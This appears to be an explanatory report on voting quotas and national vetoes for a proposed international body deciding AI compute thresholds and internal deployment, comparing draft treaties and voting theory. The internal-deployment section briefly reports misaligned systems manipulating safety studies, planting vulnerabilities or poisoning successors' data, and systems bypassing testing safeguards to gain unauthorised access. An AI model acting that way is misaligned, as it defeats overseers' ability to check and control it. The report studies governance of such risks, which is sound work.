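# Supermajority votes and national vetoes in an international body for high-risk AI decisions

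## Which AI decisions would an international body put to a vote?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted proposals for an international organisation with authority over the riskiest steps in developing artificial intelligence. Its member states would make binding decisions through a board, whose name varies between drafts. The board would decide, among other things, how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and whether a company may use a powerful new system internally. The founding treaty could require a large share of the votes, such as three-quarters, or give certain countries a veto, to keep a narrow or hasty majority from loosening the limits. No body with these powers exists as of December 2026, so arguments about such rules draw on draft treaties, voting theory and the experience of other international organisations.

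### Compute and compute thresholds

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system. The usual unit for training is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run's compute is the total number of these operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures the speed of hardware. A data centre that sustained 10¹⁹ operations a second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

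Regulators are interested in compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", and more capable models can do more damage. Both relationships are loose. Still, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a fixed amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. Depending on the proposal, training runs above the threshold are prohibited, require permission or are monitored.

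Thresholds of this kind already exist in law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to assess the risks and report serious incidents. A former US executive order set reporting requirements for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under either rule, a developer that meets the requirements may train a model of any size. Drafts of international agreements are generally stricter. Scholefield and her co-authors list proposals with thresholds starting at 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range. Some drafts set several thresholds. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

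Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the board votes to raise the limit to 10²⁵. Every developer in every member state could then use ten times as much compute without further approval. The board would have approved a class of future systems that no one has been able to examine.

Votes to change the compute threshold would come up often. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems (the most advanced of their time) has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, so developers would soon reach any fixed threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so an unchanged threshold allows more capable systems every year, and a cautious board might want to lower it. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states review the threshold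 at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, two researchers who defend compute thresholds, have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three practical strengths of compute as a proxy: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. The early estimate matters most to a board that votes before a model is built, because nobody can test the model yet. The same report warns against using compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how people later distribute and use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) also cites four techniques by which a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding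 an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) surveyed the literature and found that some researchers favour well-made compute thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do, but the UK's AI Security Institute, whose work consists largely of such tests, has stated that they cannot currently certify a system as safe. Compute is probably best understood as a coarse first screen that helps decide which projects deserve attention but is weak evidence about any particular model.

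### Internal deployment

A finished model can have effects without being released to the public. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used internally, and company practice fits the prediction. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic's staff reported that a preview version made them on average four times as productive.

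Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt that an AI system is safer while a company uses it only internally, before release. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, because they trust their employees more than anonymous customers. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching new training runs. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use, because it doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does. Regulators therefore depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

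Using AI systems to do AI research adds to the danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate safety studies, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release because what a company does with its best system today shapes the products it later releases. The effects may also reach beyond the company. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026), a joint statement by 22 political leaders, cited capable systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

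A compute threshold does not settle whether internal deployment should go ahead. The threshold applies before training and covers only the amount of compute. A decision on internal deployment is made once a particular system exists, so it can take account of tests on that system, the permissions it would receive and the people who would oversee it. A model trained within the compute limit might still be unfit to run a laboratory's experiments unsupervised.

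It is hard to decide when such a vote is due, because companies adjust their internal systems continuously and there is no launch date to use as a checkpoint. Experts also disagree about which systems count as internal. Charnock and colleagues define them by the task, so they include models that do sensitive internal work but are also sold to the public. Kwon and Casper's definition excludes those models.

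### Majorities, blocking minorities and vetoes

The quota is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority is a quota of more than half, and a supermajority is any higher quota. On a board of 12 members with one vote each, a proposal needs 7 votes under a simple majority, or 9 if the treaty sets the quota at three-quarters.

Every quota also sets a blocking minority, the smallest number of members whose refusal defeats a proposal. On a 12-member board that requires 9 votes, the blocking minority is four, because a proposal can still pass if three members refuse, but a fourth refusal leaves only eight votes. For a board of *n* members that needs *q* votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1.

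A veto, by contrast, belongs to a specific member. A country that holds one can defeat a proposal even if the other eleven board members support it, while a member without a veto still needs three allies to block a proposal.

| Rule on a board of 12 | Votes needed to pass | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 5 |
| Three-quarters | 9 | 4 |
| Three-quarters, with a veto for one country | 9, without that country's refusal | 4, or that country alone |
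| Unanimity | 12 | 1, whichever member it is |

These figures assume that the quota applies to the whole membership, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Many organisations count only the votes cast, and if a treaty specifies only "three-quarters", it is unclear which rule applies. If two of the twelve members abstain and only votes cast are counted, three-quarters of the remaining ten is 7.5, so the proposal needs 8 votes to pass and three opponents can block it.

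### What sets these decisions apart from routine business

Most of an international organisation's votes are on routine business, such as adopting a budget, hiring staff and approving a work programme. If the board overspends one year, it can cut the next year's budget, and the cost falls mainly on the organisation and its members. A simple majority suits these decisions because deadlock would do more harm than an occasional bad decision.

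Permission for a larger training run may be much harder to take back. The board can lower the threshold again, but a model trained in the meantime still exists, and someone may have copied or stolen it. Similarly, a company can switch off an internally deployed system, but the code it wrote and the training data it produced may already be part of the next model. These problems might never arise, since a higher threshold doesn't oblige anyone to start a larger run, and many internal systems will do ordinary work without causing trouble. But the board would have to vote without knowing whether they would.

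The harm may also fall on people who had no part in the decision. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, a moderator asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Scholefield and her co-authors report that researchers prefer international agreements to purely national rules partly because such harms cross borders, and partly because competition between states could lead each to neglect safety. A government that votes to relax a limit may get most of the benefit while other countries carry part of the risk, which is rarely true of a vote on a budget.

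### International AI institutions in December 2026

None of the existing international forums on AI can set a binding compute limit or forbid a company from using a system internally. The UN General Assembly created the two broadest in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts and publishes an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities. The dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together once a year. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the two "mostly powerless" because neither can enforce anything, and noted that they do not cover military uses of AI.

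In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote even on the appointment of the experts. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate, who called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel* that Russia and China voted in favour.

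Whether a vote meets a quota can depend heavily on which states are counted. Of the 119 states that voted yes or no, 98 per cent voted yes. But three-quarters of all 193 UN members would be 145, so the same 117 votes would have fallen well short under a whole-membership rule. Even with a lopsided majority, a binding decision about training runs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be hard to carry out without the consent of the country that objected, where all three are based.

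The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. That same week, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told an audience that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Some governments have since asked for more. In a September statement published by the President of Finland, 22 signatories urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states is much less than letting them vote on a limit, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed.

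The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use", so it covers internal deployment. But developers still decide whether to shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The list of supporters has since grown. The Dutch government named nine governments and nine companies, and two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

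On 23 November, at the close of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted member states to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's list of the framework's elements includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but no compute limit or voting rule. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will handle any negotiation.

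## What voting rules have been proposed?

Researchers have already proposed several voting rules that the negotiators of a framework like Guterres's could start from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), published two draft treaties in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a new version in November. Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those above 10²², thresholds MIRI describes as best guesses, but their voting rules have little in common.

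The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different kind of body in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a coalition of countries that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He models the coalition on Intelsat, the international organisation that once ran shared communications satellites. MacAskill calls the note "work-in-progress" and expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

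An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), sets thresholds but leaves the voting rule to later negotiations.

| Proposal | Who sits on the board | Ordinary quota | Quota for high-risk decisions | Who holds a veto | Who may change compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, September 2025 | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | Simple majority | Two-thirds for exemptions from the training ban | Nobody | Expert staff propose; the board decides by consensus or, failing that, by simple majority |
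| MIRI, November 2025 | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Consensus | Each board member, including over the technical body's decisions | The technical body proposes; the board must agree |
| MacAskill, January 2026 | Countries with more than 1% of the investment; the United States has 52% of votes | Simple majority of votes | Two-thirds of votes plus two-thirds of founding members (the appendix omits the founders' count) | Nobody by name; the United States has an implicit veto through its share of votes | The organisation, apparently by simple majority |
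| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | A future agency |

### Seats and ordinary votes

MIRI's September draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party would have one vote in a Conference that meets at least once a year to set overall policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would make most of the binding decisions about AI training, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work.

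Article III of the treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website reserves five council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The Conference elects the other ten members by region for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, which is eight votes if all members vote. The permanent five would have guaranteed seats, as they do at the UN, but no veto. Even voting together, they would need three more members to defeat an ordinary proposal.

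Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team had dropped most of this. The November draft has no Conference, and its council starts with two members, the United States and China. The council's own decisions require consensus, so either country can block a proposal. Other countries can join the treaty, but they get a vote only if they become council members. The council may invite some of them to take part in its debates and see sensitive information. Council members also fund the regular budget.

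MacAskill would allocate votes by investment instead of by country. Every country with more than 1% of the investment in the project would sit on the board, with votes in proportion to its share. The United States would hold 52%. The other eight founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. MacAskill would reserve a further 10% for countries that comply with the rules, whether or not they join, and later investors could buy the rest. Companies could also buy non-voting shares.

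Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States could supply alone. MacAskill defends this rule because he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States dominates anyway, so a design that gave it much less control would probably never be adopted. He also expects decisions to be faster if the United States controls everyday matters. To protect the other members, the simple-majority rule would not cover a separate list of major decisions.

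### Exemptions, training runs and deployment

MIRI's September draft requires a larger majority for exceptions to the training ban. Article IV, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, lets the council authorise "specific carveouts" by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption may allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight. The Director-General, whose appointment also needs a two-thirds vote, must consider the activity safe.

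If two-thirds means two-thirds of the whole council, an exemption needs ten votes and any six members can block it. The five permanent members would be one vote short of blocking an exemption on their own. But the text doesn't say whether absences and abstentions count. If only votes cast count, an exemption could pass by seven votes to three.

Under the November draft, an expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body would grant the same exemptions, and each would stand unless a council member vetoed it. The United States and China would each have more power to stop an exemption than any member of the September council. But an exemption would not need ten votes in favour, so in this respect the draft with national vetoes is also the more permissive one.

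Most supervised training runs would never come to a council vote. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the September draft requires the government concerned to report the plan in advance and give the agency's staff access to the training code and data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may proceed. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, but a government that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal to the Director or the council.

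The November rule for these runs is much stricter. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side may refuse or demand changes. A laboratory in France or India would therefore need two foreign governments to approve every training run of this size, even though such runs are well below the ban threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the technical body would then monitor the run and could pause it if something alarmed its staff.

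MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deployment, the release of model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters, which let anyone who has them run it) and the principles the AI is trained to follow. The main text of his note requires the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) for these decisions, but the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty's rule, the United States might win a major vote with the support of later investors alone, even if every other founder objected. The main text's rule better serves MacAskill's aim of placing "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions.

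His appendix also has a longer list, which adds the choice of company to develop AGI, the exclusion of countries that want to join, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The entry on deployment reads only "When to deploy a model", which could mean public release alone or include internal deployment. Neither of MIRI's articles on its council sets a special quota for internal deployment. Under the September draft, a vote on internal deployment would presumably require a simple majority, as "all other decisions" do.

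MacAskill supplements votes with physical and technical controls. Founding members would host the project's data centres, half of them in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing control of the project once it has built AGI. Although he does not discuss it, the kill switches might also give each founder something close to a veto, regardless of the treaty's voting rules, because a founder that had lost a vote could threaten to shut the data centres down.

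### Why the November draft gives its council members vetoes

In the notes to Article III, Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, the leading countries in AI. They expect the two to have "an outsized say over restrictions, supply, and research" under any realistic arrangement. A veto writes this influence into the treaty and reassures each government that the other can't use the technical body against it.

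The notes give a similar reason for letting the two countries verify compliance separately. Each government would keep gathering its own intelligence and run its own checks. This should satisfy each side that the other is complying while requiring both to give up as little autonomy as possible. The treaty would centralise only the functions that must be in one place, such as maintaining and clarifying the limits on research and training.

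Another reason is that Scher and colleagues want a technical body that can decide quickly, and they argue that the agreement will be more flexible if few parties have to consent to changes. This is plausible with two members, at least while their governments are still talking to each other, but less so as the council grows. The draft allows for more members, possibly including other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. Every member has a veto, so if Russia, Britain and France joined, five governments could block a decision instead of two. The members would then have to choose between a small council that decides quickly and a larger one in which more countries feel secure.

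The draft does not name those future members. According to its notes, the permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with substantial economic and military resources, will join the treaty only if it suits their security and economic interests. States would bargain over who gets a council seat, and with it a veto. This is realistic about how such treaties come about, but it leaves the draft with no criterion for deciding which countries should have a veto. If India asked for one, the United States and China would find no grounds in the text for accepting or refusing.

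### Changing the compute threshold

MIRI's September draft requires fewer votes to raise the compute threshold than to exempt a single project from it, even though a higher threshold benefits every developer. The Technical Secretariat proposes changes to the threshold, and the council tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. With all fifteen members voting, the council could raise the threshold worldwide with eight votes, but would need ten to exempt one medical project.

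The number of votes needed to change the threshold could be even lower, because the council may meet with two-thirds of its members, which is ten. If only ten attended and all of them voted, six votes would be enough, which is well under half of the council. Abstentions would reduce the number further.

The drafters probably expected the council to lower thresholds, since an agency worried about superintelligence would want to tighten them quickly as algorithms improved. The Director-General could make urgent changes alone for thirty days. But the same voting rule applies to raising a threshold, so a council that wanted larger training runs could use it to allow them.

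MacAskill's design has a similar gap. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The organisation could change this limit as it learned more about AI capabilities, but the design does not list such changes among the major decisions. The most natural reading is that they need only a simple majority, so the United States could raise the limit on its own. A government that objected might argue that the list is not exhaustive, or that changing a number in the treaty counts as an amendment, which requires two-thirds. It would be better to settle this in the treaty text before a vote.

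The November draft is the hardest to loosen, since both the United States and China would have to accept a higher threshold. It is also hard to tighten, because either government can refuse a lower threshold, and the technical body can get around a refusal only through the Director-General's temporary power.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would discuss changes to these thresholds at their yearly review, but a new international agency would make the changes. The parties would commit only to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency.

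Miotti specifies that the agency may lift the ban only if it has "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty's articles do not specify who would judge the evidence, or by what majority. Lifting the ban is probably the most consequential decision in the treaty, yet a country that joined would not know in advance how many others had to agree. A country that lost the vote could still leave, because any party may withdraw on six months' notice when it believes that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

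Domestic law offers some precedent for letting an agency adjust thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU AI Act assigned revisions of its thresholds to the EU's AI Office, the former US executive order to the Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047, a Californian bill, to a state agency. Governments and legislatures can overrule these officials or change the law. An international agency would instead answer to its member states, so the treaty needs a rule for how they decide.

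Many drafts do not suggest a starting compute threshold for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and the level at which they prohibit training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four focus on verification and do not specify any.

### Joint laboratories and shared off-switches

Some proposals would ban the most dangerous research everywhere except in one international laboratory. *Taking control* (2023) describes a Multinational AGI Consortium, a highly secure facility that would be the only place allowed to do work above the ban's threshold. Regulators certified by the Consortium would review other projects above a lower "danger" threshold. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is similar. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as channelling all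 frontier development through a single international entity under strong international institutions. Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* includes an International AI Safety Commission and a joint laboratory called GUARD.

An ordinary regulator's board decides what other organisations may train. If the international body ran a joint laboratory, its board would also approve that laboratory's experiments, and members might be eager for results from a project they had paid for. No competitor could lawfully attempt the same work, so a careless majority on this one board could be enough to create a dangerous system.

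*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the American and Chinese governments. Their intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and a Consortium of governments steers AI progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how to make all use of compute visible to governments but has "no actual decision procedures". In the discussion of that critique, one participant doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence in the Consortium, because China would object to any rule that allowed others to outvote it. If that is right, the Consortium would end up with something like the council in MIRI's November draft, however many governments belonged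 to it.

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would make it easy to stop AI development. One international organisation would control most of the world's advanced computing power, in a small number of monitored facilities. Harsher penalties would need more votes, so restricting a country's access to the newest models would take fewer votes than cutting its supply of computing power. A large enough minority of member states could pause AI progress even if the organisation's leadership opposed it. A minority could also switch off computing facilities remotely. The proposal suggests a threshold of about 30% of members for this shutdown, but allows for a higher one, possibly above half.

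The 30% threshold is meant to be low enough that a coalition cannot protect a dangerous project by declining to act, but high enough that one or two countries cannot abuse the off-switch. On a board of twelve, 30% rounds up to four members, which is also the number needed to block a proposal under a three-quarters rule. Blocking a proposal only withholds a new permission, however, whereas four members with an off-switch could interrupt work that the board had already approved. The proposal would also leave individual states able to attack the facilities as a last resort, so it would place the facilities far from cities. This is unlikely to reassure many governments, especially those that host the facilities.

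### A three-quarters vote combined with national vetoes

None of the four texts in the table combines a three-quarters vote of the board with vetoes for particular countries. MIRI's September draft has a two-thirds quota and no vetoes. Its November draft has vetoes, but its council is too small for a three-quarters quota to be meaningful. MacAskill's double majority comes closest because a proposal must pass two tests, but his highest quota is two-thirds and the American veto is implicit.

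The combination of a supermajority and national vetoes draws on precedents in other organisations. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need three-quarters of the votes to waive an obligation. The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen on substantive matters, with no permanent member voting against. A treaty that combined the WTO's threshold with the Security Council's vetoes would be new for AI, although both rules have long been used elsewhere.

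*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) directly addresses the choice between a quota and a veto for AI chips that enforce rules about their own use. Several states would have to approve each new set of rules, and the old set would eventually expire. If every state had to approve, any one of them could halt the whole industry by refusing. The alternative is a quota that requires *k* approvals out of *n*.

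Under a veto, AI development could proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. The paper suggests that this requirement might be justified for a technology whose risks are global and possibly existential. The veto would be less disruptive if it applied only to chips used for AI research. Chips that run existing systems, especially critical ones, could operate under fixed baseline rules that prevented their use for research, so hospitals and power grids would not depend on the outcome of a diplomatic dispute.

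The same baseline rules could make a quota easier to accept. A state could decline new rules it disliked and fall back on the baseline, so the majority could not impose the new rules on its chips. But the baseline would be more restrictive, and the state could do no frontier research for as long as it declined the new rules. According to the paper, major states would probably find that unacceptable, which suggests that they would still ask for a veto over the rules themselves.

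## Why require three-quarters of the board instead of half?

There are two arguments for requiring three-quarters of the board instead of half. First, a simple majority may approve a decision that benefits its members at the expense of the others. Second, members who all want to avoid dangerous systems may still approve one by mistake. A country worried about its interests needs either its own veto or enough allies to form a blocking minority. To prevent a mistake, enough members must notice the problem and vote no, but it doesn't matter which members they are.

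### The cost of being outvoted

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. They weigh external costs against decision costs. External costs are the losses that person expects from decisions others make against their wishes. These costs fall as the required share of votes rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would harm them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the required share, steeply near unanimity.

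Bargaining makes agreement much harder to reach as the voting threshold nears unanimity. If a board of 12 needs only seven votes and one member demands too much for its support, the others can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity they need every member's consent, so each member can hold out for most of the benefit.

The best quota minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Drafters should raise it as long as requiring one more vote reduces external costs by more than it adds to decision costs. If only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, as Buchanan and Tullock note in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

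The best quota is higher when harm is irreversible, because the losses last longer. Suppose an outvoted country loses one unit a year from a decision and discounts future losses at 5% a year. If the board reverses the decision after two years, the total loss is about 2 units. If nobody can ever reverse it, the total is about 20. The loss from being outvoted is then ten times as large, while the effort of reaching agreement is the same, so it is worth requiring more votes. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where a city may require near-consensus among the neighbours before letting an owner put land to a new use. They expect a simple majority to be ideal for only a limited set of decisions.

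*The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) cites the economist Guttman's 1998 objection that unanimity also blocks many projects that are worthwhile overall but leave somebody worse off. If approving a bad project and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes, and gains and losses are symmetric, a simple majority minimises the sum of the two. This is a good argument for using a simple majority in routine business, but it is weaker for a large training run, because a wrong rejection is easier to correct than a wrong approval.

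Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same trade-off to states. They predict that groups of similar states will choose lower voting thresholds, according to the summary in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A board that seats the United States, China and countries with no AI industry would be very mixed, so it would probably need a high threshold. Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting every member's legitimate interests.

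The cost model cannot produce a quota that all governments would accept. It assumes that people choose the rule without knowing whether they will later win or lose, so they have a reason to pick one that works well for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. Governments negotiating an AI treaty already know which of them have leading AI companies. Unlike Barbados, the United States can expect to be asking for permission, so the two would calculate different best quotas.

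Weak enforcement is another reason for a high quota, because an outvoted country may ignore the result. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003) models an organisation that cannot force its members to follow a vote, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of conditions. Noncompliance is more of a problem when the board tightens a limit than when it loosens one, since a country that voted against larger training runs has nothing to comply with if the board allows them.

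### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Messner and Polborn calculate the best voting quota for irreversible projects. In their model, a group can start a project immediately or wait and vote again in a second period. Each member knows whether it would gain from the project in the first period, but has an even chance of gaining or losing in the second, so waiting gives everyone more information. A higher quota makes members more cautious about bad projects, because they can trust the later vote to stop such projects. It also makes members more willing to approve good projects at once, because they fear that a later vote to approve them would fail.

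When the model averages over good and bad projects, the best quota lies between 7/11 of the votes (63.6%) and the smallest workable quota of at least two-thirds. For a board of 15, the size of the council in MIRI's September draft, the best quota is ten votes, whereas three-quarters would require twelve. Ten votes is also the draft's quota for exemptions, if that quota is a share of the whole council.

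The model gives both periods equal weight, whereas *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) gives the future more. In its model, a large electorate votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. A vote to remain allows another vote later, but a vote to leave is final. The share of people who would benefit from leaving in the short term changes from one period to the next. Remaining has extra value because it preserves the option to leave, so leaving is worthwhile only if the share who benefit exceeds one half by at least that value. If the future matters enough and most people usually lose from leaving, it is best never to leave.

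Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the quota too low can do much more damage than setting it too high. Under a simple majority, voters may expect the others to vote to leave soon anyway. Voting to stay then seems pointless, so those who would benefit in the short term vote to leave, and the electorate leaves quickly even though everyone would have been better off staying. A high enough quota makes a quick exit unlikely, which gives voters a reason to vote to stay.

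A board that votes on the compute threshold every year could have the same problem. A government that expects the others to raise the limit next year gains little by refusing this year. But the comparison assumes that keeping the old limit does no lasting harm, which may be false. And the comparison supports a high quota only for votes that loosen a limit, because the board can reverse a tighter limit at its next meeting.

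### How often would a board approve an unsafe system?

The argument from error applies even if every member wants the same outcome. Suppose a board of 12 must decide whether a company may use a new system internally. Each member investigates independently, and votes yes with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. These probabilities are only illustrative. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly *k* members vote yes:

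C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here *p* is 0.8 for a safe system and 0.3 for an unsafe one, and C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 12. Three-quarters of the board is nine votes, so the chance of approving a safe system is the chance of getting 9, 10, 11 or 12 votes, which is 23.62% + 28.35% + 20.62% + 6.87%, or about 79.5%. By the same calculation, the board would approve 0.17% of unsafe systems. Under a simple majority of seven votes, it would approve 98.1% of safe systems and 3.9% of unsafe ones.

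If two named members also have vetoes, both must vote yes, along with at least seven of the other ten. The board then approves 0.8² × 87.9% = 56.3% of safe systems and 0.3² × 1.06% = 0.10% of unsafe ones.

The best rule depends on the harm ratio, which is how many times worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to reject a safe one. Suppose safe and unsafe proposals are equally common. Compared with a simple majority, the three-quarters rule rejects 18.6 more of every hundred safe systems and stops 3.7 more of every hundred unsafe ones, so it is better if the harm ratio is above 18.6 ÷ 3.7, or about 5. Adding the two vetoes rejects another 23.2 safe systems per hundred but stops only 0.074 more unsafe ones per hundred, so the vetoes are worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 314. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, both thresholds are nine times as high, at about 45 and 2,800.

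A treaty could also set a different quota. A yes vote is 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and a no vote is 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.286 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios for all the votes gives the odds that the system is safe, and the board should approve it if the odds exceed the harm ratio. Eight yes votes and four no votes give odds of 17 to 1, while nine and three give 159 to 1. A quota of nine is therefore best if the harm ratio is between 17 and 159.

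| Votes needed out of 12 | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Harm ratio at which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98.1% | 3.9% | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 8 | 92.7% | 0.95% | 1.8 to 17 |
| 9 | 79.5% | 0.17% | 17 to 159 |
| 9, including two named members | 56.3% | 0.10% | None |
| 10 | 55.8% | 0.02% | 159 to 1,484 |
| 11 | 27.5% | 0.002% | 1,484 to 13,854 |
| 12 | 6.9% | 0.00005% | 13,854 to 129,307 |

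The vetoes are never the best choice in this example, because all the members are equally good judges and there is no reason to give two of them more weight. A quota of ten approves almost as many safe systems as a quota of nine with two vetoes, and less than a quarter as many unsafe ones. A veto could reduce errors if its holder were much better informed than the others, but otherwise it has to be justified by members' interests.

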